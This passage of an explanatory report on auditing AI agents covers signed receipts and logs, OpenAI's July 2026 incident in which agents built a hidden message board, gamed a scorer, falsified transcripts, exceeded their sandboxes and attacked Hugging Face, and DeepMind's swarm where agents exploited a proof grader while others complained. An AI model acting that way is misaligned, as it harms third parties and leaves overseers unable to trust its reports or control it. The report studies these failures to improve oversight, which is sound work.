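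In tests on artificial workloads, the prototype detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to present two versions of the history. As with the keyed chain, this result follows from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that the program works as designed. The record is reliable only up to the last value published before an intruder takes over the machine. Publishing more often leaves less of the record exposed but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals, and they concede that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who already agree on an auditor. The hotel and the company could agree on one in their contract, so they would have little need for a blockchain.

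### VST and its structured messages

VST, a system that looks for signals that might predict share prices, makes the contents of the record easier to check. Some agents propose signals, others evaluate them, and a predictor estimates several rounds of feedback in advance so that the system can skip them. The paper calls the messages A2A, but they use the system's own format, not the Agent2Agent protocol.

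Each message has an envelope that lists its sender, its one recipient, its place in the sequence, its type and who may see it. The original content follows, then a section on where it came from and whether the system kept or discarded the result. Software can use these fields to enforce rules that would be hard to apply to prose. For example, the predictor's guesses must not reach the evaluators, who might start to agree with them, and the gateway can reject any such message by checking only its address.

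Li and colleagues compared this structured version with one that gave the predictor the same information as free text. The predictor's attempts to skip ahead succeeded 97.5% of the time in both versions. Structure did not improve the signals. Among the 100 that looked best during development, the median ratio of return to risk on unseen data was 0.27 with structured messages and 0.86 with free text. Each version ran only once, for 1,646 and 1,100 rounds, although the comparison of signals used equal numbers of rounds. The argument for structure is therefore that it makes checking easier, which is also how Li and colleagues present it.

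An outsider couldn't rely on VST's log as evidence, because its developers promise not to edit past entries but don't hash or sign them, and don't claim that anyone would detect a change. They also didn't test the protections by sending a forbidden message to see whether the gateway would stop it. Structured messages and signed receipts could work well together, since a receipt for `"amountCents": 12000` is less open to dispute than a receipt for a paragraph of prose.

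### Completeness, confidentiality, delay and storage

Storage is the easiest of these to handle because receipts of around 500 bytes take up very little space. Delay is also manageable if nobody needs the published proof before acting. Completeness and confidentiality are harder, partly because they conflict.

Zhao checks completeness by finding a point that every relevant action must pass and comparing its records with the agent's. In an example he made up for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window for one email to a journalist. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. If the server's records are complete, that one email disproves the claim. To support the claim, an auditor would need to match every external email at the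 gateway with an approval. If records were missing, the right verdict might be that nobody can tell whether the claim is true.

A's company could do the same with its bank statement. If the statement shows a payment of 1,200 dollars to a hotel and the company has no receipt for it, the receipts are incomplete, even though each one is valid. This works for actions that cost money or pass through a gateway, but two agents that only agree on a price floor may leave no other record to check against.

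Keeping more records gives an organisation more data that could leak. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content or identifiers that link records together. Brömme would limit this by publishing hashes immediately only for high-impact events, such as payments and approvals, and handling routine messages in batches or locally. Somebody would then have to decide in advance which messages are high-impact, and might treat the hotels' agreement to charge at least 200 dollars as routine conversation.

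The Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so a company can open three records for an auditor without opening the other thousand. But if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole group of events, the auditor can read all of them. Hashes can also reveal short records, because anyone can hash the words "approved" and "refused" and see which result matches the logged hash. Short records therefore need random data added before hashing.

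Permanent logs can also conflict with duties to delete personal data. A company can delete the original message and leave only its hash on the blockchain, but Sello publishes the encrypted receipt itself, and nobody can remove it. If the owner destroys the decryption key, the receipt becomes unreadable, but so does every earlier receipt encrypted to the same key. Figuera lists the loss of that key as a weakness. An owner who expects to delete some records early can keep the others readable by using different keys for the two groups.

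### Incentives to issue receipts

Sello depends on services that gain little from it. A hotel that issues receipts has to run extra software, look after a signing key and create evidence that customers can use against it. Figuera admits that services currently have no reason to take part and puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Developers can try a package called sello from PyPI, the public index of Python software.

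He suggests three things that might change this. Regulators could require receipts, payment systems could refuse to settle transactions without them, or customers could pay more to deal with services that issue them. He points to the EU AI Act's logging duties as an example of regulation, but those cover only logs under a company's own control. They wouldn't oblige a hotel to sign receipts for somebody else's agent, so a regulator would need a new rule to require that.

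Tying receipts to payment looks like the most promising way to get them adopted. A payment company that has to settle disputes over bookings by agents would benefit from a signed record of what each side agreed. It could make a receipt a condition of payment, and the hotel would then have to provide one to get its 120 dollars, even if it saw no other use for receipts. Large customers could also require receipts in their contracts, just as they already require invoices in a certain form.

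The hotel also has its own reasons to want signed records, mainly ones the other side has signed. If A's company denies ordering the room, A's signed request is more useful to the hotel than a receipt the hotel wrote itself. The company, in turn, wants the hotel's signature on the price. An exchange in which each side releases its signature only when it gets the other's would serve both, and neither would have to issue receipts as a favour.

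The incentive problem mostly disappears within a single organisation. A company that runs hundreds of agents also runs many of the tools, databases and message services they use, so it can require each of those to sign receipts and send them to a log that the agents can't write to. If an agent tampered with its transcript, the transcript would then contradict the services' records. Outsiders would still have to trust the company, unless someone else held copies of the log's roots.

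## The OpenAI agents' unsanctioned message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the company had not provided. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's systems kept the messages, which were readable text, and the agents' transcripts, but the company didn't connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended.

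Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report describes what its systems detected and how staff responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents wrote and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

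### How the board started

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the exercises have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

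All the sandboxes could access the same internal server, which supplied software packages. Agents that were stuck on their exercises explored this server, noticed traces of other agents, and found that they could leave text there for each other. On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

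The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without solving anything. They held back from submitting them because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. No such scorer existed, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

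By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Between three and six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it, which is one argument for giving agents a legitimate channel for reporting.

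### What OpenAI was monitoring

OpenAI had a security tool that detected suspicious network and account activity, and monitors that raised alerts when systems failed. Its programs for detecting misconduct in models' recorded reasoning mainly covered employees' use of coding agents, not research runs. The ExploitGym runs also lacked the safety filters and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

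Before the July board, agents had already left each other notes on the package server, starting on 12 May during training. People at OpenAI came across this activity more than once. The table is based on OpenAI's account.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
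| 27 June | The security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Replaced the server, fixed the known weakness and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
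| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

The July board had been running for almost eleven days when the alert came on 19 July. The security tool had detected the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, not their messages. Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and locked the agents out on 13 July.

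Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure both to notice signs and to act on them. The failure to act seems more serious, because by 27 June the responders had found a message board and understood that agents were using it, yet the test carried on. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the board's significance in early July. They treated the problem as a security fault in one server. The replacement server started without the old messages, and agents were posting on it the day after testing resumed.

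OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. However, OpenAI was assessing its own system after learning what to look for, and no outsider has checked the claim.

An alert also helps only if people respond to it differently than they did in June. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

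OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning it had recorded during training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool. OpenAI had these records before the July tests but searched them for this pattern only after the incident.

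### Matching messages to agents

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the main board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. The copy contained about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. Agents had split many of the files into hundreds of pieces. Messages usually carried a name the agent had chosen for itself, but any agent could post under any name, so a name didn't prove who had written a message.

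To test how well the records matched, the investigators drew 100 ordinary messages at random from the week of 7 to 13 July. An AI system then searched the transcripts for the exact action that had posted each one. It found the action for 93 messages, identified only the agent for six, and could not trace one. In the six cases, the action was usually missing because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's machine had erased part of it.

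This test had already revealed a serious gap in the evidence. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In an earlier sample, 15 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three to those transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

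It then used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board, nearly 1,200 in all. The investigators learned only from this larger set that some agents had falsified entries in their transcripts. If they had received only the first set and no copy of the board, they could not have measured how much was missing.

Their final estimates of coverage were as follows:

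| What the records should contain | Estimated share captured | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that agents exchanged through the package server | At least 95% | OpenAI's estimate, which the investigators did not check closely |
| Board activity by agents whose transcripts they had | Well over 95% | 99 of 100 sampled messages |
| Board activity recorded in those transcripts | A bit over 90% | 93 of 100 sampled messages |

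Multiplying the first and last rows suggests that the investigators had both the message and a record of the agent writing it for about 86% of what agents sent through the server. The sample was small, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower. With 93 successes out of 100, the real share could reasonably be anywhere from 86% to 97%. One failure in 100 is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%, so the sample alone doesn't quite justify "well over 95%".

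These shares exclude messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, such as through files on outside services. The investigators' searches suggested that these messages were a small minority of the traffic.

The sample also couldn't include any messages agents had deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw none succeed. The investigators consider serious alteration unlikely, although by 19 July agents had administrator powers over the system that ran the server, and there were no transcripts of that takeover for the investigators to check.

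The timing of events is less certain than it looks in the published charts. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the order of two discoveries, and the investigators mention inaccurate times as one possible reason why some agents seemed to have made a discovery before the agent that publicised it.

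### Falsified entries

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified entries so that they showed a command or result different from what had happened on the agent's machine. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small test and easy to recognise. They found no agent that had removed an earlier entry, though many wanted to.

The agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, which often described these tests. At least 20% expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts. Those that gave a reason said they wanted to deceive the scorer they imagined, not people.

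The real share is probably higher than 7%, because the AI system that searched for falsified entries missed several, including one by the agent that had started the board. A more thorough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues argue that if this had happened, they would expect to see attempts of intermediate sophistication too, and they saw none. That is a good argument for the week they studied, but agents later gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

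OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This may mean that those logs correctly stored whatever they received, even when an agent had falsified it first, or that the monitors use different logs from the ones the investigators read. Neither report explains the difference, and the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

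The difference matters because OpenAI's expanded monitoring examines actions as well as reasoning, and a falsified entry could mislead it.

### 350 hours of reading

At 20 seconds each, the 63,000 ordinary messages would take one person 350 hours to read, or almost nine weeks of full-time work. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. If each had read for twelve hours a day, they would have had 216 hours between them, enough to read about 60% of the messages without opening a file or a transcript. Twenty seconds is a low estimate, because the messages were full of abbreviations and hard to follow without the surrounding exchange.

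Reading the messages live would have been easier to arrange. They arrived over about five days, at an average of roughly 520 an hour. If each took 20 seconds to read, three people reading around the clock could have kept up except at the busiest times. OpenAI could have afforded the readers, but it did not know which board to read.

The transcripts were far longer, and many ran to several million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read all 1,300. Those transcripts came only from the agents that had found the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

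By 20 July the part of the package server that held the board contained about 20 million entries. In an initial inspection of a sample that an AI system had selected, fewer than 5% of entries, apart from the messages, looked like normal use. An employee who opened ten entries at random would almost certainly have seen something odd.

### AI analysts

Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, and wrote reports on what they found. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

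The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, so the investigators couldn't check everything. Some of the errors they caught were major. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human researcher would have avoided most of these mistakes, but couldn't have done the work in the time available.

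GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and 122 of the nearly 1,200 transcripts in the larger set came from agents running on it. The investigators noticed that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it said the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

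The investigators found no sign that an AI analyst had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed. This matters less for findings that can be checked directly, since software can verify a signature and a person can look up the action that posted a message. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is weaker because it depends on how an AI system interpreted more than a thousand transcripts. An analyst that was too generous to the agents would have made them look less deceptive than they were.

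A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to show that model confidential transcripts. OpenAI's own monitoring also relies on AI readers, and could have the same weakness if the reader and the agent run on similar models.

### The terms of the investigation

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced on 6 July. Their terms excluded the boards that agents had used in training since May, the later takeover of OpenAI's systems, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

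As a result, the independent investigation doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to notice the board. The account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI reports several embarrassing facts, including the decision to let the test continue in June, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But an outsider might have asked who knew about the board in May and why the warning went no further.

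OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30. It also withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

They took no payment but received free API credits. They also acknowledge a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

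OpenAI's cooperation improved the evidence. The company had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. It also repeated the test that showed its first selection of transcripts was inadequate, and then supplied a better selection. But the investigators could only request data, not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they still had to trust the company's statement that the transcripts were unredacted.

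### Would signatures or outside records have helped?

The agents adopted signatures themselves. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted in another's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages with Ed25519, the scheme described in the first section. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published public keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

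Each key belonged to a name that an agent had made up, so the signatures didn't identify the agent to OpenAI. They mainly helped the agents trust one another's instructions, including those for further intrusions.

The agents in these tests did not have OpenAI's official tool for communication between agents. If the company had provided it and required a signature on every message, but the agents had stayed on their improvised board, the official log would have been empty or nearly empty, even if every signature in it was valid. Signatures would also have added little to the later reconstruction, since the investigators identified the agent behind 99 of 100 sampled messages without them.

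Signed requests to the package server would have been more useful. Until early July, many research runs shared a single credential for it, so the credential didn't show which agent had made a request. If each run had had its own signing key, held by software outside the sandbox, the server could have recorded which run wrote each entry. The investigators would not have needed AI analysts to search the transcripts for the authors.

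Records stored where the agents couldn't alter them could have resolved several of the remaining doubts. If the server had copied each new entry to such storage, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had deleted messages before 20 July, and they would have had exact times for the messages. With a separate log of the commands that actually ran in each sandbox, they could also have found falsified entries too subtle to spot in a transcript, much as Dai and colleagues' independent ledger exposed altered records.

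The agents gained administrator powers both inside their sandboxes and on the server, so the recorder would have to run on machines they didn't control. It would still miss conversations on outside services, and it would have raised an alarm only if somebody had specified what it should detect. In June, OpenAI's responders had an alarm and had found the board, but they let the test continue.

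## Google DeepMind's experiment with a sanctioned message board

OpenAI's agents built their message board without permission. In a separate experiment, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents an official board from the start. When some of them began to cheat, others warned their peers and complained to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not set out to study cheating.

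### The task and the channels

The agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The statements included easy exercises, classical theorems and open questions. One open question was whether every Fermat number (a number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1) is square-free, meaning that no prime divides it twice. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, which presented them as peers at a scientific conference. Each also had a randomly assigned mathematical persona, according to the technology site tbreak.

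The agents had four official channels:

| Channel | Who could read it during the run | Its part in the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Public message board | All the agents | Carried public warnings |
| Direct messages | The agents in the conversation | Spread the cheating method, and also warnings about it |
| Library of accepted proofs | All the agents | Spread false proofs, and let other agents discover them |
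| Feedback endpoint | Nobody monitored it | Received complaints and suggested repairs |

Paglieri and colleagues read the complaints afterwards. They also quote direct messages and the agents' working notes, so the direct messages were hidden from other agents but not from the researchers.

The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the organisers would detect cheating and give it no credit. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that only an automatic grader enforced this, and that it didn't fully check whether a proof established the intended statement. Once an agent got a proof accepted, no other agent could get credit for that problem.

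### Twenty-seven minutes

The run began at 11:18 UTC. By 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems, or about one every 90 seconds. An agent called prover-theta then found a way to make the grader accept false proofs. Over the next 27 minutes, agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems, or about one every 48 seconds.

The platform automatically copied every accepted proof into the library. Agents looking there for good methods found the false proofs, worked out why they had passed, and saved the method in their own notes. Some also shared it in direct messages.

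Paglieri and colleagues divide the agents into four groups, and Clark (2026) lists each group's share in *Import AI 472*. Exploiters (9%) ignored the rule, and converts (5%) hesitated, then cheated. Whistleblowers (24%) refused to cheat and objected, while the other 62% never learned of the exploit. Of the 38 agents that noticed it, 24 objected and 14 cheated.

Other research has found far less resistance. In Sumer Vaid's 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents based on six models, 94% of agents that had seen an accepted cheating solution copied one, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026). The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models differed, but the high share of objectors at Google DeepMind may be specific to that model, its instructions or the conference setting.

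The agents that switched to cheating gave two kinds of reason. One saw false proofs pass without penalty and wrote that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to compete "with math alone" but switched after cheaters kept taking the problems it was working on. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, people decide whether to conform partly by predicting what others will do. The agents' notes fit that pattern, though this is only an analogy with human behaviour.

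Prover-beta discovered the cheating after it lost a hard problem and examined the winning proof. It told three peers in direct messages that they had been "swindled", filed bug reports and stopped work until the organisers dealt with the cheating. Prover-rho tested the exploit in its own workspace but didn't submit a false proof. It posted a warning on the public board, filed a report and left the simulation. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. It had also guessed that the organisers had planted the open questions to test the agents' honesty. If other agents suspected a test, some may have objected because they expected researchers to judge them.

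Clark reports that two converts, prover-zeta and prover-iota, also suggested fixes for the grader. An agent that reports a fault may therefore also be exploiting it.

The complaints did not change the outcome, because agents couldn't remove false proofs from the library, reopen problems or penalise anyone, and nobody at Google DeepMind intervened. Someone reading the complaints as they arrived would have had little time to act. No open problems were left after 27 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes OpenAI now gives its staff to rule out a false alarm.

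An automatic alarm would have been faster and wouldn't have required interpreting any messages. The organisers knew which of the 71 problems mathematicians had never solved, so the grader could have stopped the run and alerted a person as soon as it accepted a proof of one of them.

### The argument for official channels

Paglieri and colleagues use the experiment to argue against simply cutting off communication between agents. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes the main steps of their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

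1. Agents that have no legitimate way to communicate will set up hidden channels.
2. Open channels can spread misconduct, but they also let agents detect it and warn others.
3. Operators should therefore provide channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored".

The run gives some evidence for the second step, but it did not test the first step or the recommendation.

#### Would agents without a channel make one?

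Paglieri and colleagues cite two incidents at OpenAI. One is the July message board. In the other, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki. They were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they used the wiki to pool answers to their task, as Clark describes. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered.

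These incidents show that some agents without an official channel will make their own, but not whether an official channel would have prevented this. All of Google DeepMind's agents had a channel, so the experiment had no comparison group without one. The agents on the wiki were also sharing answers in order to cheat, and they would have had the same reason to use the wiki if an official board had banned sharing answers.

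Incidents are also a poor guide to how often isolated agents look for a channel, because nobody reports on the ones that just do their work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and about 1,200 used the improvised board. Many of the others may never have come across it, but the figures aren't evidence that every agent without a channel will look for one.

Training could be part of the explanation. OpenAI suspects this is true of its own agents, which it had rewarded for working together through an official tool. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also connects the incidents to training in which agents work under a coordinating agent. If this explanation is right, an official channel during training can make hidden channels more likely later, which is nearly the opposite of the claim in the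 first step.

A better test would run the same model on the same task many times, with no channel in some runs, an unmonitored board in others and a monitored board in the rest. Researchers could then count the messages that agents sent outside the permitted channels, though they would need a separate record of network and file activity.

#### Do open channels carry warnings?

In this run, Prover-beta found the false proof because the library was open to everyone, and it could warn others because it had direct messages. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. That seems only partly right. Prover-theta found the exploit alone and would probably have used it anyway, but other agents learned it from the library, so fewer agents would probably have cheated without the library.

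The operator could also keep the board and change the library so that the platform holds back each new proof until it has passed a slower, stricter check. Agents could still warn one another, and false proofs would spread less easily, but honest methods would also take longer to share.

The open board also failed to get an urgent warning to every agent. Prover-rho posted the warning where all of them could read it, but 62 never learned of the exploit. An official channel needs some way to get urgent messages to agents and people who are busy with something else.

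Paglieri and colleagues contrast their run with cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and few objected. Anderson suggests another reason why few agents objected at OpenAI. Agents were unlikely to find the message board there unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those most likely to object may never have seen it. At Google DeepMind, every agent had access to the board and the library from the start. The two companies also used different models and tasks. Open channels may have helped Google DeepMind's agents object, but one run isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the other differences.

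According to tbreak, the same split between cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. But repeating the same set-up can't show whether agents would behave this way with a different model or if the cheating were harder to recognise.

Agents may also be less willing to report a peer if the consequences are severe. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven models and found that an agent supervising another might not assess it accurately if a poor review could get the other agent shut down, as Fortune (2026) reports. Some critics think the result may owe more to the experiment's design, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). At Google DeepMind, the whistleblowers asked the organisers to take away credit, and no agent risked being shut down, so it is unclear whether they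 would have reported a peer they expected the company to switch off.

#### Would agents use a monitored channel?

Nobody monitored the complaints in Google DeepMind's experiment, so it didn't test the kind of channel that Paglieri and colleagues recommend. Making a monitored channel "attractive", as they put it, is also difficult. An agent that wants to cheat has a reason to avoid a board that people read, though an agent that wants help with honest work has little reason to. OpenAI's agents held back correct answers because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and agents with something to hide might avoid a monitored board for the same reason.

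A monitored board could be useful even if cheaters stay away from it. When agents have no official channel, a message in an odd place might be a harmless request for help. Once they have one, a monitor has reason to investigate messages anywhere else immediately. This benefit is an inference, and it depends on the operator watching the other places where agents can leave text.

Paglieri and colleagues present a choice between groups of agents that form by accident, through hidden channels, and groups that operators design with governance in mind. But an operator can provide a board for agents that should cooperate and isolate those that should work alone. For example, an attractive board would spoil a company's test of what one agent can do by itself.

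### Sanctions among agents

The whistleblowers recognised the cheating but had no means to stop it, which Paglieri and colleagues call "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They doubt that repairing graders is enough, because agents search for weaknesses quickly and persistently, so they draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. The proof library is also a shared resource, and false proofs make it less useful to everyone.

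They recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences, along with ways to resolve disputes and rules that the agents help to make. For a first false proof, for example, the platform might remove the proof and reopen the problem. After a second, it might stop the agent from submitting for ten minutes, and after a third, suspend the agent until a person has reviewed the case. Agents could also vote on whether to mark a library entry as disputed.

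The whistleblowers themselves mostly suggested making the grader stricter, which would have been the better remedy here, since a program can check what a proof establishes. Sanctions seem more useful where no program can settle the question. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example of marketing agents that compete for rewards and post misleading material. Readers may disagree about whether a claim is misleading, so somebody has to judge it.

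Agents can judge each other badly. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which twelve agents built a computer game together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into it. GPT-5 had technical problems and said little, which made the others suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to see the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. GPT-5 had never been a saboteur, but the others agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2, the vote to expel GPT-5 was unanimous, and GPT-5 apologised.

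Requiring agreement among the agents would not have protected GPT-5. Agents should probably be able to freeze a disputed proof for a few minutes, since that is easy to reverse, while a person decides on lasting penalties. A cheater could still abuse the freeze by challenging honest proofs to slow down its rivals.

### What verified identity would add

The 18,000 posts on the German wiki came from agents using 3,700 self-chosen names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). If a moderator had banned a name, the agent could have chosen another. It could also have filed a complaint in a rival's name. Signatures would help with both problems if the operator issued each agent one key and didn't let agents create more.

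Signed complaints would let the operator distinguish ten agents making the same accusation from one agent making it ten times. The platform could then freeze a proof automatically once, say, three different agents had challenged it. But three copies of the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who checked independently. An accusation that a proof is wrong can at least include the proof, which anyone can check whether or not they trust the accuser.

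A penalty only works if the agent can't escape it by starting again under a new key. Within one company, the operator can prevent that by controlling the keys. Between companies, it would often make more sense to penalise the principal. If a hotel's agent repeatedly overcharges, banning that agent achieves little, because the hotel can start a new one. With a registry like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose, customers could hold the hotel responsible.

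An agent needs a history to earn a good reputation, but many agents exist only for one task, and a score for such an agent would lose its value when its run ended. A score for the underlying model would be a poor guide to an agent's conduct, because exploiters and whistleblowers in Google DeepMind's experiment ran on the same model. Agents may also make poor use of any reputation scores they receive, since Anthropic has found that they struggle to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers. For now, a record of how a company's agents have behaved in past transactions is probably more informative than a score for any one agent.

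### The cost of reporting a peer

Prover-beta stopped proving theorems after it complained, and prover-rho left altogether. Both gave up the chance of further credit while the cheaters took the remaining problems. If a developer used this kind of credit to train the next model, the training would reward the cheaters and penalise the whistleblowers. Nobody has reported that this happened.

Peers might also retaliate against an agent that complains. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents with conflicting goals worked on the same software. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage. None of those agents was a whistleblower, but an agent might react similarly to a peer whose complaint could make it lose the task. The risk increases if every agent can see a verified name on each complaint. Chan and colleagues have a similar fear for human whistleblowers.

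One solution is for the reporting agent to sign its complaint and encrypt it so that only the operator can read it and verify who sent it. Other agents would not see the name, but they might still guess who had complained, especially if only one agent had opened the false proof. Some agents may not need this protection, since Prover-rho put its name to a public warning without being asked. However, its peers in that run had no power to punish it.

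The operator could also make up for the time agents spend on a complaint, for example by reopening the problems they lost to false proofs. Giving a bonus for each report would be riskier, because agents that had learned to cheat a grader for credit might also learn to accuse their peers for credit.

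## Messages that people can read but not understand

A monitored message board helps only if the people monitoring it understand what the agents write. In September 2026, Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, reported that agents in its simulated societies had developed shorthand that outsiders could struggle to follow. The messages used ordinary words, and the researchers had a full record of them.

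### Emergence's simulated societies

The agents lived in Emergence World, a simulated town with real New York weather and live news. They had roles and long-term memories, earned and spent a currency, voted, and could amend a constitution. They also had more than 120 tools, including web browsing and code execution. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) explain that most tests of agents last minutes or hours, whereas deployed agents may work for weeks or months.

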